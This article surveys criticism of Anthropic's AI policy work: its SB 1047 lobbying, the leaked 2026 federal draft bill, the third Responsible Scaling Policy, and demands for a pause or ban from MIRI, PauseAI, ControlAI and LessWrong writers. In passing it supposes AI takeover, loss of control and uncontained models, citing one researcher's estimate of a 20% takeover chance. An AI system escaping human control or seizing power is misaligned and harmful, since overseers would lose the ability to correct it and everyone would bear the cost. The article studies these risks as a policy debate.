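# Criticism of Anthropic's policy positions by LessWrong writers and AI pause advocates

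## Who the critics are and what they and Anthropic want

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. It makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned for years that AI could end in catastrophe, while the company competes to build the most capable AI. A loose group of critics share the warning and argue that Anthropic's dealings with governments and the public do not match it. They say the company's lobbying weakens AI safety bills, from California's SB 1047 in 2024 to a draft federal bill that leaked in 2026. They also say that its strategy and public messages make a race between AI companies look respectable, and that it asks governments for less than its leaders' own stated probabilities of catastrophe from advanced AI would warrant.

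Most of the critics fear a catastrophe involving superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially every mental task. They expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, in the extreme case without human involvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that this process had started across the industry, including at Anthropic.

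### The critics and their demands

LessWrong is an internet forum whose members have argued about superintelligence since 2009. Oliver Habryka, who runs it, is a long-standing critic of Anthropic, but the forum itself has no policy platform, and its writers range from Anthropic employees to people who want the company to close. The organisations around the forum make more definite demands.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) from its governance team drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Coalition members would restrict research into better algorithms and limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training runs above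 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but new ones would have to be trained with fewer operations than some models already on the market when MIRI published the draft.

To check compliance, governments would locate the world's AI chips and allow concentrations of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, only in monitored facilities. (The H100 is a data-centre chip from Nvidia; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Scher and colleagues are most apologetic about the limits on research, which they defend on the grounds that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP to train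 now would fall below the 10^24 limit in a little over two years, and dangerous training would eventually be possible on consumer computers.

The halt could last decades. Conditions for lifting it might include a record of years of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions against violators, and could then disrupt a project by other means. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan gives up benefits and the American lead, and creates some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political will does not exist, and propose a staged path that begins with transparency measures. They address governments rather than Anthropic because, on their 2025 estimate, a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone.

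PauseAI, a volunteer movement that started in 2023 and is active in more than 15 countries, asks for a pause, or moratorium, on the development of more capable frontier AI, whether by law, by treaty or by agreement among developers. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, describe the pause as a tool they would drop for a better one. They chose it partly because a movement needs a single clear demand, and they largely leave groups such as MIRI and ControlAI to draft policy. They also agree with Anthropic that pausing unilaterally is not a long-term solution. The movement therefore wants company heads to support a pause publicly. At a London march in February 2026, PauseAI (2026) called on the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to back one, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already done in principle.

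ControlAI, a nonprofit that briefs legislators, wants an international ban on superintelligence. Powerful AI short of superintelligence would still exist under the ban. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* (June 2026) accuses the company of signalling caution to worried audiences and acceleration to investors while committing itself to nothing. Andrea Miotti, the group's founder, says an enforced global ban must come before any plan to build superintelligence safely, and leaves open whether anyone should ever carry out such a plan.

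These groups are allies only up to a point. In a LessWrong thread, Miotti denied that ControlAI's leaders had been deceptive about extinction risk and complained that Habryka had been making vague accusations against the organisation for years.

### What they ask of Anthropic itself

The mildest critics want Anthropic to lobby better, and their complaints are compatible with wanting the company to exist. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published a list of complaints, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces along with Amodei's reply. Calvin objected that the leaked draft bill relied on preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. He also objected to the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's own written rules on the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. He said Anthropic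 had removed its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the RSP changes as necessary flexibility and granted that the company could have handled the draft bill better.

Other critics want Anthropic to call for a halt. Nate Soares of MIRI, who posts on LessWrong as So8res, took no confident position in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) on whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than competitors. But Soares argued that anyone who does so has a greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a more specific plan. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United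 States is serious. The United States would then try hard to reach an international deal, for which Lifland offers MIRI's draft as one of two models. Lifland wants development to resume, slowly, only if the negotiations fail and China seems determined to race regardless.

Some critics think Anthropic should not build frontier AI at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger whose essays also appear on LessWrong, argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that people helping to make something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason. Samin, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, considers alignment work at Anthropic tolerable, but not work that advances capabilities.

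The essay that provoked Mowshowitz, *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), is the fullest LessWrong case against this last demand. "SURA" stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander agrees that a global pause offers the best chance of survival, but argues that without one, the only time left for careful work is the lead that safety-minded companies hold over the rest, perhaps two months, perhaps six. They could use that time for alignment research with models on the brink of superintelligence, but a company that had already quit would no longer have a lead.

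In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), an AI safety researcher, answered that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving defends a version in which a company stops its frontier training, moves staff to alignment and products, and starts again if nobody follows. He also doubts that it is easier to ask for a conditional pause, in which a developer promises to stop building new frontier models if every other major developer credibly does the same. Keeping that promise means acting on ambiguous evidence about rivals, which companies rarely do. LessWrong readers gave Alexander's post 515 points and Irving's 438, a rough sign of how evenly the forum is divided.

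Many people on LessWrong who reject Anthropic's strategy still support its safety work. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique, begins with points in the company's favour: Claude models are less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's, commercial success helps Anthropic influence policy, and the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

### The race to the top

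That last point is central to Anthropic's own case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the odds of disaster from AI are not fixed but depend on how developers train their models, how closely they can inspect them, what safeguards they add and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Since a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, he argues, one company's caution does little to lower the total risk unless its practices spread. Anthropic therefore stays at or near the frontier to push competitors to match its safety practices, a process Amodei calls the race to the top.

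It works through several channels. Anthropic publishes technical safety research that other companies can adopt, and detailed risk analyses that should make public oversight better informed. Amodei describes hiring most concretely. Many recruits join because of a responsible practice, and Amodei asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Amodei reports that after a few such conversations, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Pressure from customers and the media sometimes has the same effect.

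The evidence for the hiring effect is mostly Amodei's word, though he is well placed to see it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the effect is real and usually good, but possibly distorted because candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a motive to praise whatever it is known for. Rivals may therefore overestimate how much those things matter to recruits.

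Being at the front is a harder problem. Amodei sees a real tension there, because a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the whole field. He adds that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz argues that if Anthropic could have much of the same influence from second place, and if its "top" is inadequate anyway, the benefit doesn't justify drawing everyone into a faster race.

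Amodei denies that the strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". CA23 interprets the company's conduct as nearly that, with the company racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment work. CA23 expects the lead to be under a month. Alexander's argument for safety-minded companies also depends on having a lead, so it differs from Amodei's defence, and evidence for one does little to support the other.

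Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* similarly warns that a slowdown might only let the least cautious developers catch up. Since September 2026 Amodei has argued for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

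Much of the disagreement is about whether today's companies can build safe AI. Mowshowitz says the race to the top makes sense only if good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Scher and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence. If they are right, Anthropic's practices will not work for the competitors who copy them.

### The range of legal measures

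The disputed measures range from public disclosure requirements to a ban. All of them would normally be laws or treaties, except the conditional pause, which is a promise by a company.

| Measure | What it does | Who backs it, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers must publish their safety rules, test results and risk reports | Anthropic |
| Mandatory audits | Outsiders must test the models and check the safeguards | Anthropic, AI Futures Project |
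| Power to block a model | A government may stop the training, use or release of a dangerous model | Anthropic, AI Futures Project, ControlAI |
| Limits on speed | Developers must wait, or use less computing power, before they improve on their newest models | Anthropic; the AI Futures Project wants stricter limits |
| Conditional pause | A developer stops if all its main rivals do | The Stop the AI Race marchers; Irving would also let one company stop first |
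| Moratorium | Nobody develops more capable frontier AI until certain conditions hold | PauseAI, MIRI, AI Futures Project |
| Ban | Nobody builds superintelligence | ControlAI |

Anthropic moved down this table during 2026. In June, when California and New York already required disclosure, Anthropic published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which also called for regular risk reports and independent evaluators. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal includes a report at least every six months, notice of serious security incidents within 15 days, and an authority that could block risky models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the mandatory tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The power to block models is a form of pre-harm enforcement,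 the legal power to act against a developer for unsafe practice before any catastrophe.

In November Amodei went further. In passages that Lifland quotes, he asks for a government power to block training inside a company as well as commercial releases, and for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company with roughly the same access as employees. He also proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a new, more capable model may not be used to improve later models. Anthropic is voluntarily adopting a 14-day version, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

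Lifland fully supports the audits and the embedded evaluators. He also supports the power to block, though with reservations, and the waiting period as a first step that should be longer. Anthropic and at least some of its critics therefore now want similar regulation short of a pause, but they disagree about the pause itself.

The bottom two rows are less neatly ordered than they look. MIRI's temporary halt could constrain developers sooner than a permanent ban on superintelligence, because a moratorium stops the next model while a ban leaves everything below its threshold legal. Much depends on where legislators set that threshold. A US bill from Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would both ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. But its definition of superintelligence includes systems that merely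 match human performance across a broad range of tasks, a much lower bar than outperforming people at essentially all of them. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence drafted by ControlAI, though bills of its type very rarely become law, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* in Out-Law News.

Advocates of a ban also support weaker measures. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* lists ControlAI among the bill's supporters. Pause advocates object less to the modest measures Anthropic requests than to its insistence that a ban cannot happen. Da Rui and Fournes call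 that belief self-fulfilling, because people who have heard that nobody can stop the race do not try to stop it.

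## How Anthropic's lobbying affected AI bills

### What Anthropic asked for on SB 1047

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it to cover models that cost more than $100 million to train and to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Each developer would have to write a safety and security protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against such harms, with enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer would also have to describe when it would shut a model down. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance.

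Under the bill, the state attorney general could sue over any breach, and a court could order a developer to shut down or delete a model. If a company submitted a clearly inadequate testing plan, the state could sue before anyone was hurt. This power was the bill's main way to prevent a catastrophe, and Anthropic wanted most of it removed.

In July 2024 Anthropic sent the legislature a seven-page letter offering to support the bill if legislators amended it. It argued that catastrophes were "still hypothetical" and best practices still changing, so the state should deter harm by holding companies "responsible for causing actual catastrophes" rather than by deciding what precautions they must take. Companies would still write safety plans, and a court could consider a plan's quality after a disaster. Anthropic also proposed dropping the new agency, which would have little to do without standards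 to enforce in advance. On 15 August Wiener announced amendments that met several of the requests.

| Clause in the July bill | Anthropic's request | Result in August |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney general may sue before any harm | Remove most of this power and rely on liability | Narrowed: no civil penalties without actual harm or an imminent threat |
| Frontier Model Division | Remove | Removed, with some duties passing to an existing agency |
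| Safety plans must give "reasonable assurance" | Leave the content to companies and let courts judge it after a disaster | Plans stayed compulsory, but the standard became "reasonable care" |
| Perjury penalties for false statements | Remove | Civil penalties replaced criminal ones |
| Whistleblower protections | Narrow | Protections stayed in the bill |
| Identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power | Remove, as a duplicate of federal rules | Checks stayed in the bill |

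On 21 August Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. The legislature passed the bill and Newsom vetoed it, according to a Lawfare article that also describes the measure as ripe for federal preemption. Newsom's main stated objection was that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power rather than by how dangerous their uses were. None of the changes in the table addressed this objection.

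It is debatable whether the August letter amounted to support. Letters to the governor about a bill normally have "Support" or "Oppose" in the subject line, and Anthropic's had neither. A LessWrong commenter pointed this out and concluded that Anthropic had not supported SB 1047. The importance of the omission is uncertain, because the evidence that the governor's staff sort letters by subject line comes from advocacy groups' advice to their members.

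### The argument over enforcement

Critics on LessWrong mostly objected to the loss of enforcement before harm occurs. One commenter argued that liability might not replace it. A developer with $5 billion can pay for $1 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it good reason to be careful. If its model does $400 billion of damage, it still has only $5 billion to lose. Liability could still work if several smaller catastrophes came well before the enormous one, but not if AI went quickly from harmless to ruinous. The commenter preferred penalties for unsafe practices even when nothing goes wrong, like those nuclear power plants face. Another reader suggested compulsory insurance, which depends on insurers pricing the risk accurately.

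Akash, who writes about AI policy on the forum, found it hard to reconcile Anthropic's dislike of enforcement before harm occurs with its statement that dangerous capabilities might arrive in one to three years. He also noted that the company had written about cyberattacks and biological weapons but not about misaligned AI. A commenter replied that Anthropic's views on enforcement and timing could be consistent if it expected to have models with these capabilities first and be able to contain them, or if it thought only federal agencies could handle the threat. The commenter was not sure either explanation was right.

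A better defence of Anthropic's position on the agency was that a new regulator might issue bad guidance, and that companies with a financial interest in avoiding disaster might do better without it. Akash answered that companies could still do whatever they thought useful, so poor guidance would mostly just waste some of their time and attention. He roughly guessed that the agency would be worth having even if the chance of good guidance was only 20 to 40%. That seems right if bad guidance is merely useless, but Anthropic worried that regulators would lock in the wrong practices while the field was still learning.

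Self-interest doesn't explain the letter very well, because Anthropic was perhaps the company best prepared to comply with SB 1047, and a strict law might have hurt its competitors more. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety practices of AI companies, thought Anthropic was doing much better than a purely selfish company would, and defended it against a hostile press article that summer. But he agreed with the article on one point, that Anthropic's policy advocacy was bad.

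### Did Anthropic try to kill the bill?

In the same article, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, accused Anthropic of "a cynical procedural move". He said its amendments touched on the remit of every committee in the legislature, which gave each of them another chance to stop the bill. Habryka responded that the claim was worth looking into and would be "pretty bad" if it held up. No committee stopped the bill, and it went on to pass.

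In November 2025 Mikhail Samin published a post on LessWrong calling Anthropic's leadership untrustworthy. On SB 1047, he alleged that the company had lobbied hard to weaken the bill, had tried to kill it, and had behaved better than other AI companies only because of pressure from its own staff. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works on Anthropic's alignment team, called the three claims "complicated, false, and false". He explained the first by saying that Anthropic had tried to replace a strong bill that could not become law with a weaker one that could. A sceptical reader asked how the leadership could have been so sure the stronger bill would fail, and whether strong support from a major AI company would have improved its chances.

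Amodei answered both questions in December 2026, in a long reply to a critic on X. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) includes a full Chinese translation of the reply. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had quickly concluded that a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company supported the bill or stayed neutral. Anthropic, with about 500 employees, did not yet count as large, and all the large companies hated the bill. He worked on the bill for hours a day over several weeks, drafted alternative structures and wrote most of the July letter himself. Anthropic then tried to persuade the rest of the industry to soften its opposition and, he believes, nearly succeeded, but the other companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. Amodei says he called the governor to repeat Anthropic's position, and that an investor made Mafia-style threats to get Anthropic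 to oppose the bill outright.

The veto is consistent with Amodei's claim that the original bill would have failed, since a weaker version failed too. But it also means the concessions did not produce a law. If his account of the private lobbying is accurate, Anthropic is unlikely to have tried to kill the bill, though he has the most reason to deny such an attempt. The public letters therefore support only the first of Samin's three allegations, and in them Anthropic openly asked for a weaker bill.

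Other parts of Samin's case rest on sources he does not name. He wrote that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who then ran its policy work, had pushed Congressman Jay Obernolte in December 2024 for federal preemption of state AI laws. A commenter replied that nobody could evaluate this without knowing what Obernolte already wanted, because Clark might have been responding to Obernolte's own plans. Obernolte did come to favour preemption, and in June 2026 he and Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The allegation also doesn't show whether Clark wanted preemption alone or in exchange for a strong federal law. Anthropic says it has held the second position since 2024.

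Hatfield-Dodds objected that several of Samin's citations came from people he knew had lied about Anthropic, and that he had non-public information suggesting otherwise, which outsiders can't check. Richard Ngo, who disclosed that most of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, complained that he often couldn't tell Samin's evidence from his inferences. Samin offered to correct factual errors. Other readers thought the discussion of his motives distracted from the documented cases.

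### New York, California and the state laws

New York's RAISE Act, another bill on frontier AI safety, passed both chambers of the state legislature in June 2025. Clark said publicly that Anthropic had given feedback and still had some concerns. He thought key definitions were too broad or unclear for companies to know how to comply, and that a company might not get a chance to fix a deficient safety plan. A LessWrong critic accused Anthropic of opposing and misrepresenting the bill, and urged employees who worked on capabilities to stop that work. Complaints like Clark's about definitions and procedure are common in lobbying and don't on their own amount to opposition. But they meant that one of the companies most sympathetic to the bill had publicly expressed doubts while the governor was still deciding whether to sign it.

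Anthropic was more supportive of California's next attempt, SB 53, which it endorsed in September 2025. The bill required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and fined those that broke their own commitments, but exempted smaller companies. Anthropic acknowledged in its endorsement that these rules would formalise what it and many competitors already did. The bill gave the state much less say than the original SB 1047 did over whether a company's precautions were good enough.

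Critics therefore called SB 53 weak. In an October 2026 exchange reproduced by Mowshowitz, Amodei replied that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version and was "not the limiting factor". In December he added that the company had earlier produced a tougher draft that became one of the inputs to the bill. He said the bill's author had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would be neutral. Amodei did not name that company or list the provisions that were dropped, so his claim is plausible but hard to check.

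He also argued that SB 53 made later victories possible. He wrote that Anthropic went on to promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key part in an Illinois law that he considers the strongest in the country. This argument is the best case for accepting a modest bill first. The later victories also make federal preemption much more important, because a federal law could undo them.

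Anthropic's public record on preemption was fairly good before the autumn of 2026. In June 2025 Amodei argued in the New York Times against a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation and asked for federal transparency rules instead (CryptoSlate, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*). A year later the company urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

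### The leaked federal draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had circulated to a few congressional offices. The company had been turning its June policy framework into legislative language. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July.

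Both bills would override state laws aimed at frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, while leaving child safety laws in place. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin concluded that the draft probably made it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law. This was the reverse of the trade Anthropic had said it wanted, in which states give up some power in return for stronger federal protection.

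To block a model under the federal replacement, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

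The draft allowed blocking AI models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The damage threshold is twice the one in SB 1047.

Hashim also objected that evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Another objection was that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counted as a safe model, so once state laws were preempted, only Congress could tighten the rules. But Hashim preferred Anthropic's draft to the FRONTIER Act on company security, failures to contain a model and the risks of automated AI research.

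Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement and answers it point by point. Cimino said that any preemption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and promised to revise the language to make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He defended including some preemption on the grounds that certain members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not restrain regulation. Mowshowitz thought the promise was an improvement but still unacceptable, because the draft was nowhere near the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had set as its condition.

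Cimino defended the court procedure on the grounds that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards, and agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz objected that those hazards are ordinary, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He noted that even the workplace safety law lets the government obtain a temporary order without notifying the employer. He wanted officials to be able to take a model down before arguing about it.

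Amodei later made a subtler argument for court review. He said an agency that can block models at will never has to develop a rigorous process, and may end up more lenient than one that must justify its decisions to a judge. This is a reasonable argument for judicial review, which Mowshowitz also wants. They disagree about whether the model should stay in use while the judge deliberates. Amodei's argument also doesn't justify a court test that lists the harms of blocking a model but not those of leaving it in use.

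Cimino said Anthropic had taken the thresholds directly from California law, and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. Mowshowitz accepted that the old numbers had been a political compromise. He thought the case for lower ones had since grown stronger, because the year's AI incidents had given legislators real examples instead of hypothetical ones.

His broader complaint was that a company circulating a bill shows Congress what it would settle for, and Anthropic had circulated a draft that he did not consider clearly better than no law. Amodei's December reply disputes that interpretation. According to 凤凰网, he wrote that the draft was only one part of a long process, that he had not read it, and that he would have gone over every word twice if Anthropic had been seriously trying to pass it. He accepted responsibility for two mistakes: the team had packaged the text so that it looked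 like a complete bill, and the preemption clause was too broad. His defence is odd because the congressional offices had asked for the text to learn what Anthropic's framework would look like as law.

### Whether the criticism had any effect

The critics had little effect in 2024. Legislators amended SB 1047 towards Anthropic's position, and the company's August letter responded to those amendments rather than to LessWrong. Amodei thinks the safety community's campaign did harm by promoting a bill that was too strong and making it a partisan issue on social media. He argues that this helped create the anti-regulation coalition that Anthropic spent much of 2025 and 2026 fighting. He gives no evidence that separates the campaign's effect from that of the technology companies and investors who opposed the bill for their own reasons.

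Anthropic's response to criticism of its leaked draft bill is the best evidence that criticism works. Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company had promised to revise it. Six weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards and leave states free to go further in most areas, according to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*. That goes beyond Cimino's promise of narrower preemption.

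Democrats also won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, which weakened Cimino's argument that a bill needed preemption to attract votes. Amodei says that Anthropic was already preparing the wider proposals he published that month, and that it had adopted its June framework without outside pressure. The critics' influence is therefore clearest on preemption, where Anthropic admitted a specific error soon after they identified it. Amodei still defends the basic approach to blocking models through the courts.

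He is not sure Anthropic will draft legislative text again. It may instead offer members of Congress an informal framework for their own bills, and judge state and federal proposals by how well they match his November principles. That might prevent another embarrassing leak, but it would give outsiders less to check. Calvin found the one-sided court test by reading the draft's wording, and a general statement of principles would not have revealed it.

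## Whether Anthropic makes an AI race respectable

Critics also accuse Anthropic of making the AI race easier to accept. They argue that its reputation for caution persuades people that competing to build dangerous AI can be responsible, which makes anyone who wants to stop look unreasonable. The accusation has four steps, and each needs different evidence.

| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
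| A company that people trust on safety says others will build the technology anyway | Its public statements |
| The company competes at the frontier | Its models, spending and stated strategy |
| Employees, investors and officials conclude that racing is compatible with caution | Signs that Anthropic's example changed their minds |
| Calls to stop look extreme | A shift in opinion against a pause, with Anthropic as one cause |

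So8res describes the usual defence among AI leaders as a belief that they can't stop the race but can take part more safely than their competitors. Amodei accepts that Anthropic speeds up the field when it is ahead. The company may once have meant to stay slightly behind the leaders. In 2023 a commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* reported hearing from an employee that Anthropic wanted to be near the front, so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front, where it would accelerate the race. Another employee remembered getting no such impression before joining, so this was probably never a firm policy.

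Employees and early investors provide some evidence for the third step. Prominent people in AI safety encouraged engineers to apply to Anthropic, and wealthy allies invested in it. Amodei says Anthropic's responsible practices attracted recruits, some of whom might otherwise have refused to build frontier AI. Others would have gone to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so Anthropic didn't change their opinion of racing. Amodei doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

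There is much less evidence about officials. The argument that one company can't slow down alone is also common across the industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* attributes it to the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and DeepMind and OpenAI were competing before Anthropic existed. Anthropic's reputation may also be fading among the people who first vouched for it. Nolan's (2026) *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* describes an acrimonious split with the safety movement that helped create the company. If Anthropic makes the race respectable because people trust it, that effect should weaken as they lose trust.

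### Amodei on "doomerism"

The main evidence for the fourth step is how Amodei talks about people who want to stop. According to ControlAI, in 2024 he dismissed a pause as the "most extreme" form of an already "extreme position" and said that Anthropic wanted the opposite. ControlAI quotes only fragments of the remark, so it is hard to tell whether he meant any pause or a particular proposal.

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he described AI as perhaps the most serious national security threat in a century or more, is better evidence. He also criticised "doomerism", which he defined as thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way. He argued that nobody could persuade authoritarian countries to stop developing AI, because the technology was so valuable and no mechanism existed to enforce a halt.

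Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with the essay's core message but disliked its treatment of opponents. He accepted that some people who predict disaster are sensationalist, but thought Amodei had treated them as representative of everyone who considers the risk very high, a group that includes some of Anthropic's own alignment researchers. Greenblatt also thought the two sides could verify and enforce a deal to slow down, for example by each destroying a large fraction of their computing power. He expected political will to be lacking, which is a different obstacle from the one Amodei named.

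Greenblatt also complained that the essay implied Anthropic "has this covered" and would be safe enough with a small lead. He guessed that even if Anthropic were three months ahead, the chance of an AI takeover would be about 20%. A reader replied that the essay hadn't given that impression, since Amodei had written that legislation was the only solution. The reader conceded that Amodei seemed to think Anthropic's own models would be fairly safe if the company could keep up its current effort.

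Another LessWrong reader wanted the head of a company like Anthropic to state explicitly what would make the company stop. Amodei later said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed in safe AI, without specifying what evidence would end that belief.

The essay does make strong pessimists easier to dismiss, and it comes from someone whose opinion of them is influential. It is much less clear whether it made readers less willing to consider a pause. It also described AI as a grave threat, which probably made some of its many readers more willing to consider one.

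### The end of the unilateral commitment

Until February 2026 Anthropic had a good answer to the accusation. It was racing, but it had promised to put certain safeguards in place as its models became more capable, whatever its competitors did, and to stop if it could not. The third version of the RSP removed that promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to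 follow alone. The policy also requires a public risk report every three to six months.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests for biological weapons, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company, since the research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports another justification, that the old rules discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

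These are serious reasons, and the last is a real flaw in the old policy. But in giving them, Anthropic came closer to fitting its critics' description. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic was now justifying dropping a safety rule by citing the race, which it had previously used to explain why it built frontier AI.

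Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a question of trust. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* did too, recalling that Anthropic employees had said in almost every conversation that the RSP was an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to, unlike vaguer assurances about not advancing capabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote that he had never believed in the RSP and asked people to notice that he had been right. A reader commenting on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where Yudkowsky had said so beforehand.

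Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the new version inside Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wanted people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that change is bad, because otherwise companies will be afraid to admit mistakes. His argument may be right about the policy, but it is little help to someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the old promise.

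The RSP is also some of the best evidence that competitors copy Anthropic. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. If competitors copy Anthropic's promises that easily, they might also copy its reasons for abandoning them.

### A promise to stop if the others stop

If Anthropic builds frontier AI only because others would do it anyway, it should be willing to promise to stop if the others stop. Protesters from the Stop the AI Race campaign marched in March and July 2026 to demand that promise. A company that makes it doesn't have to pause until every other major developer has credibly stopped, so the collective action problem is no reason to refuse.

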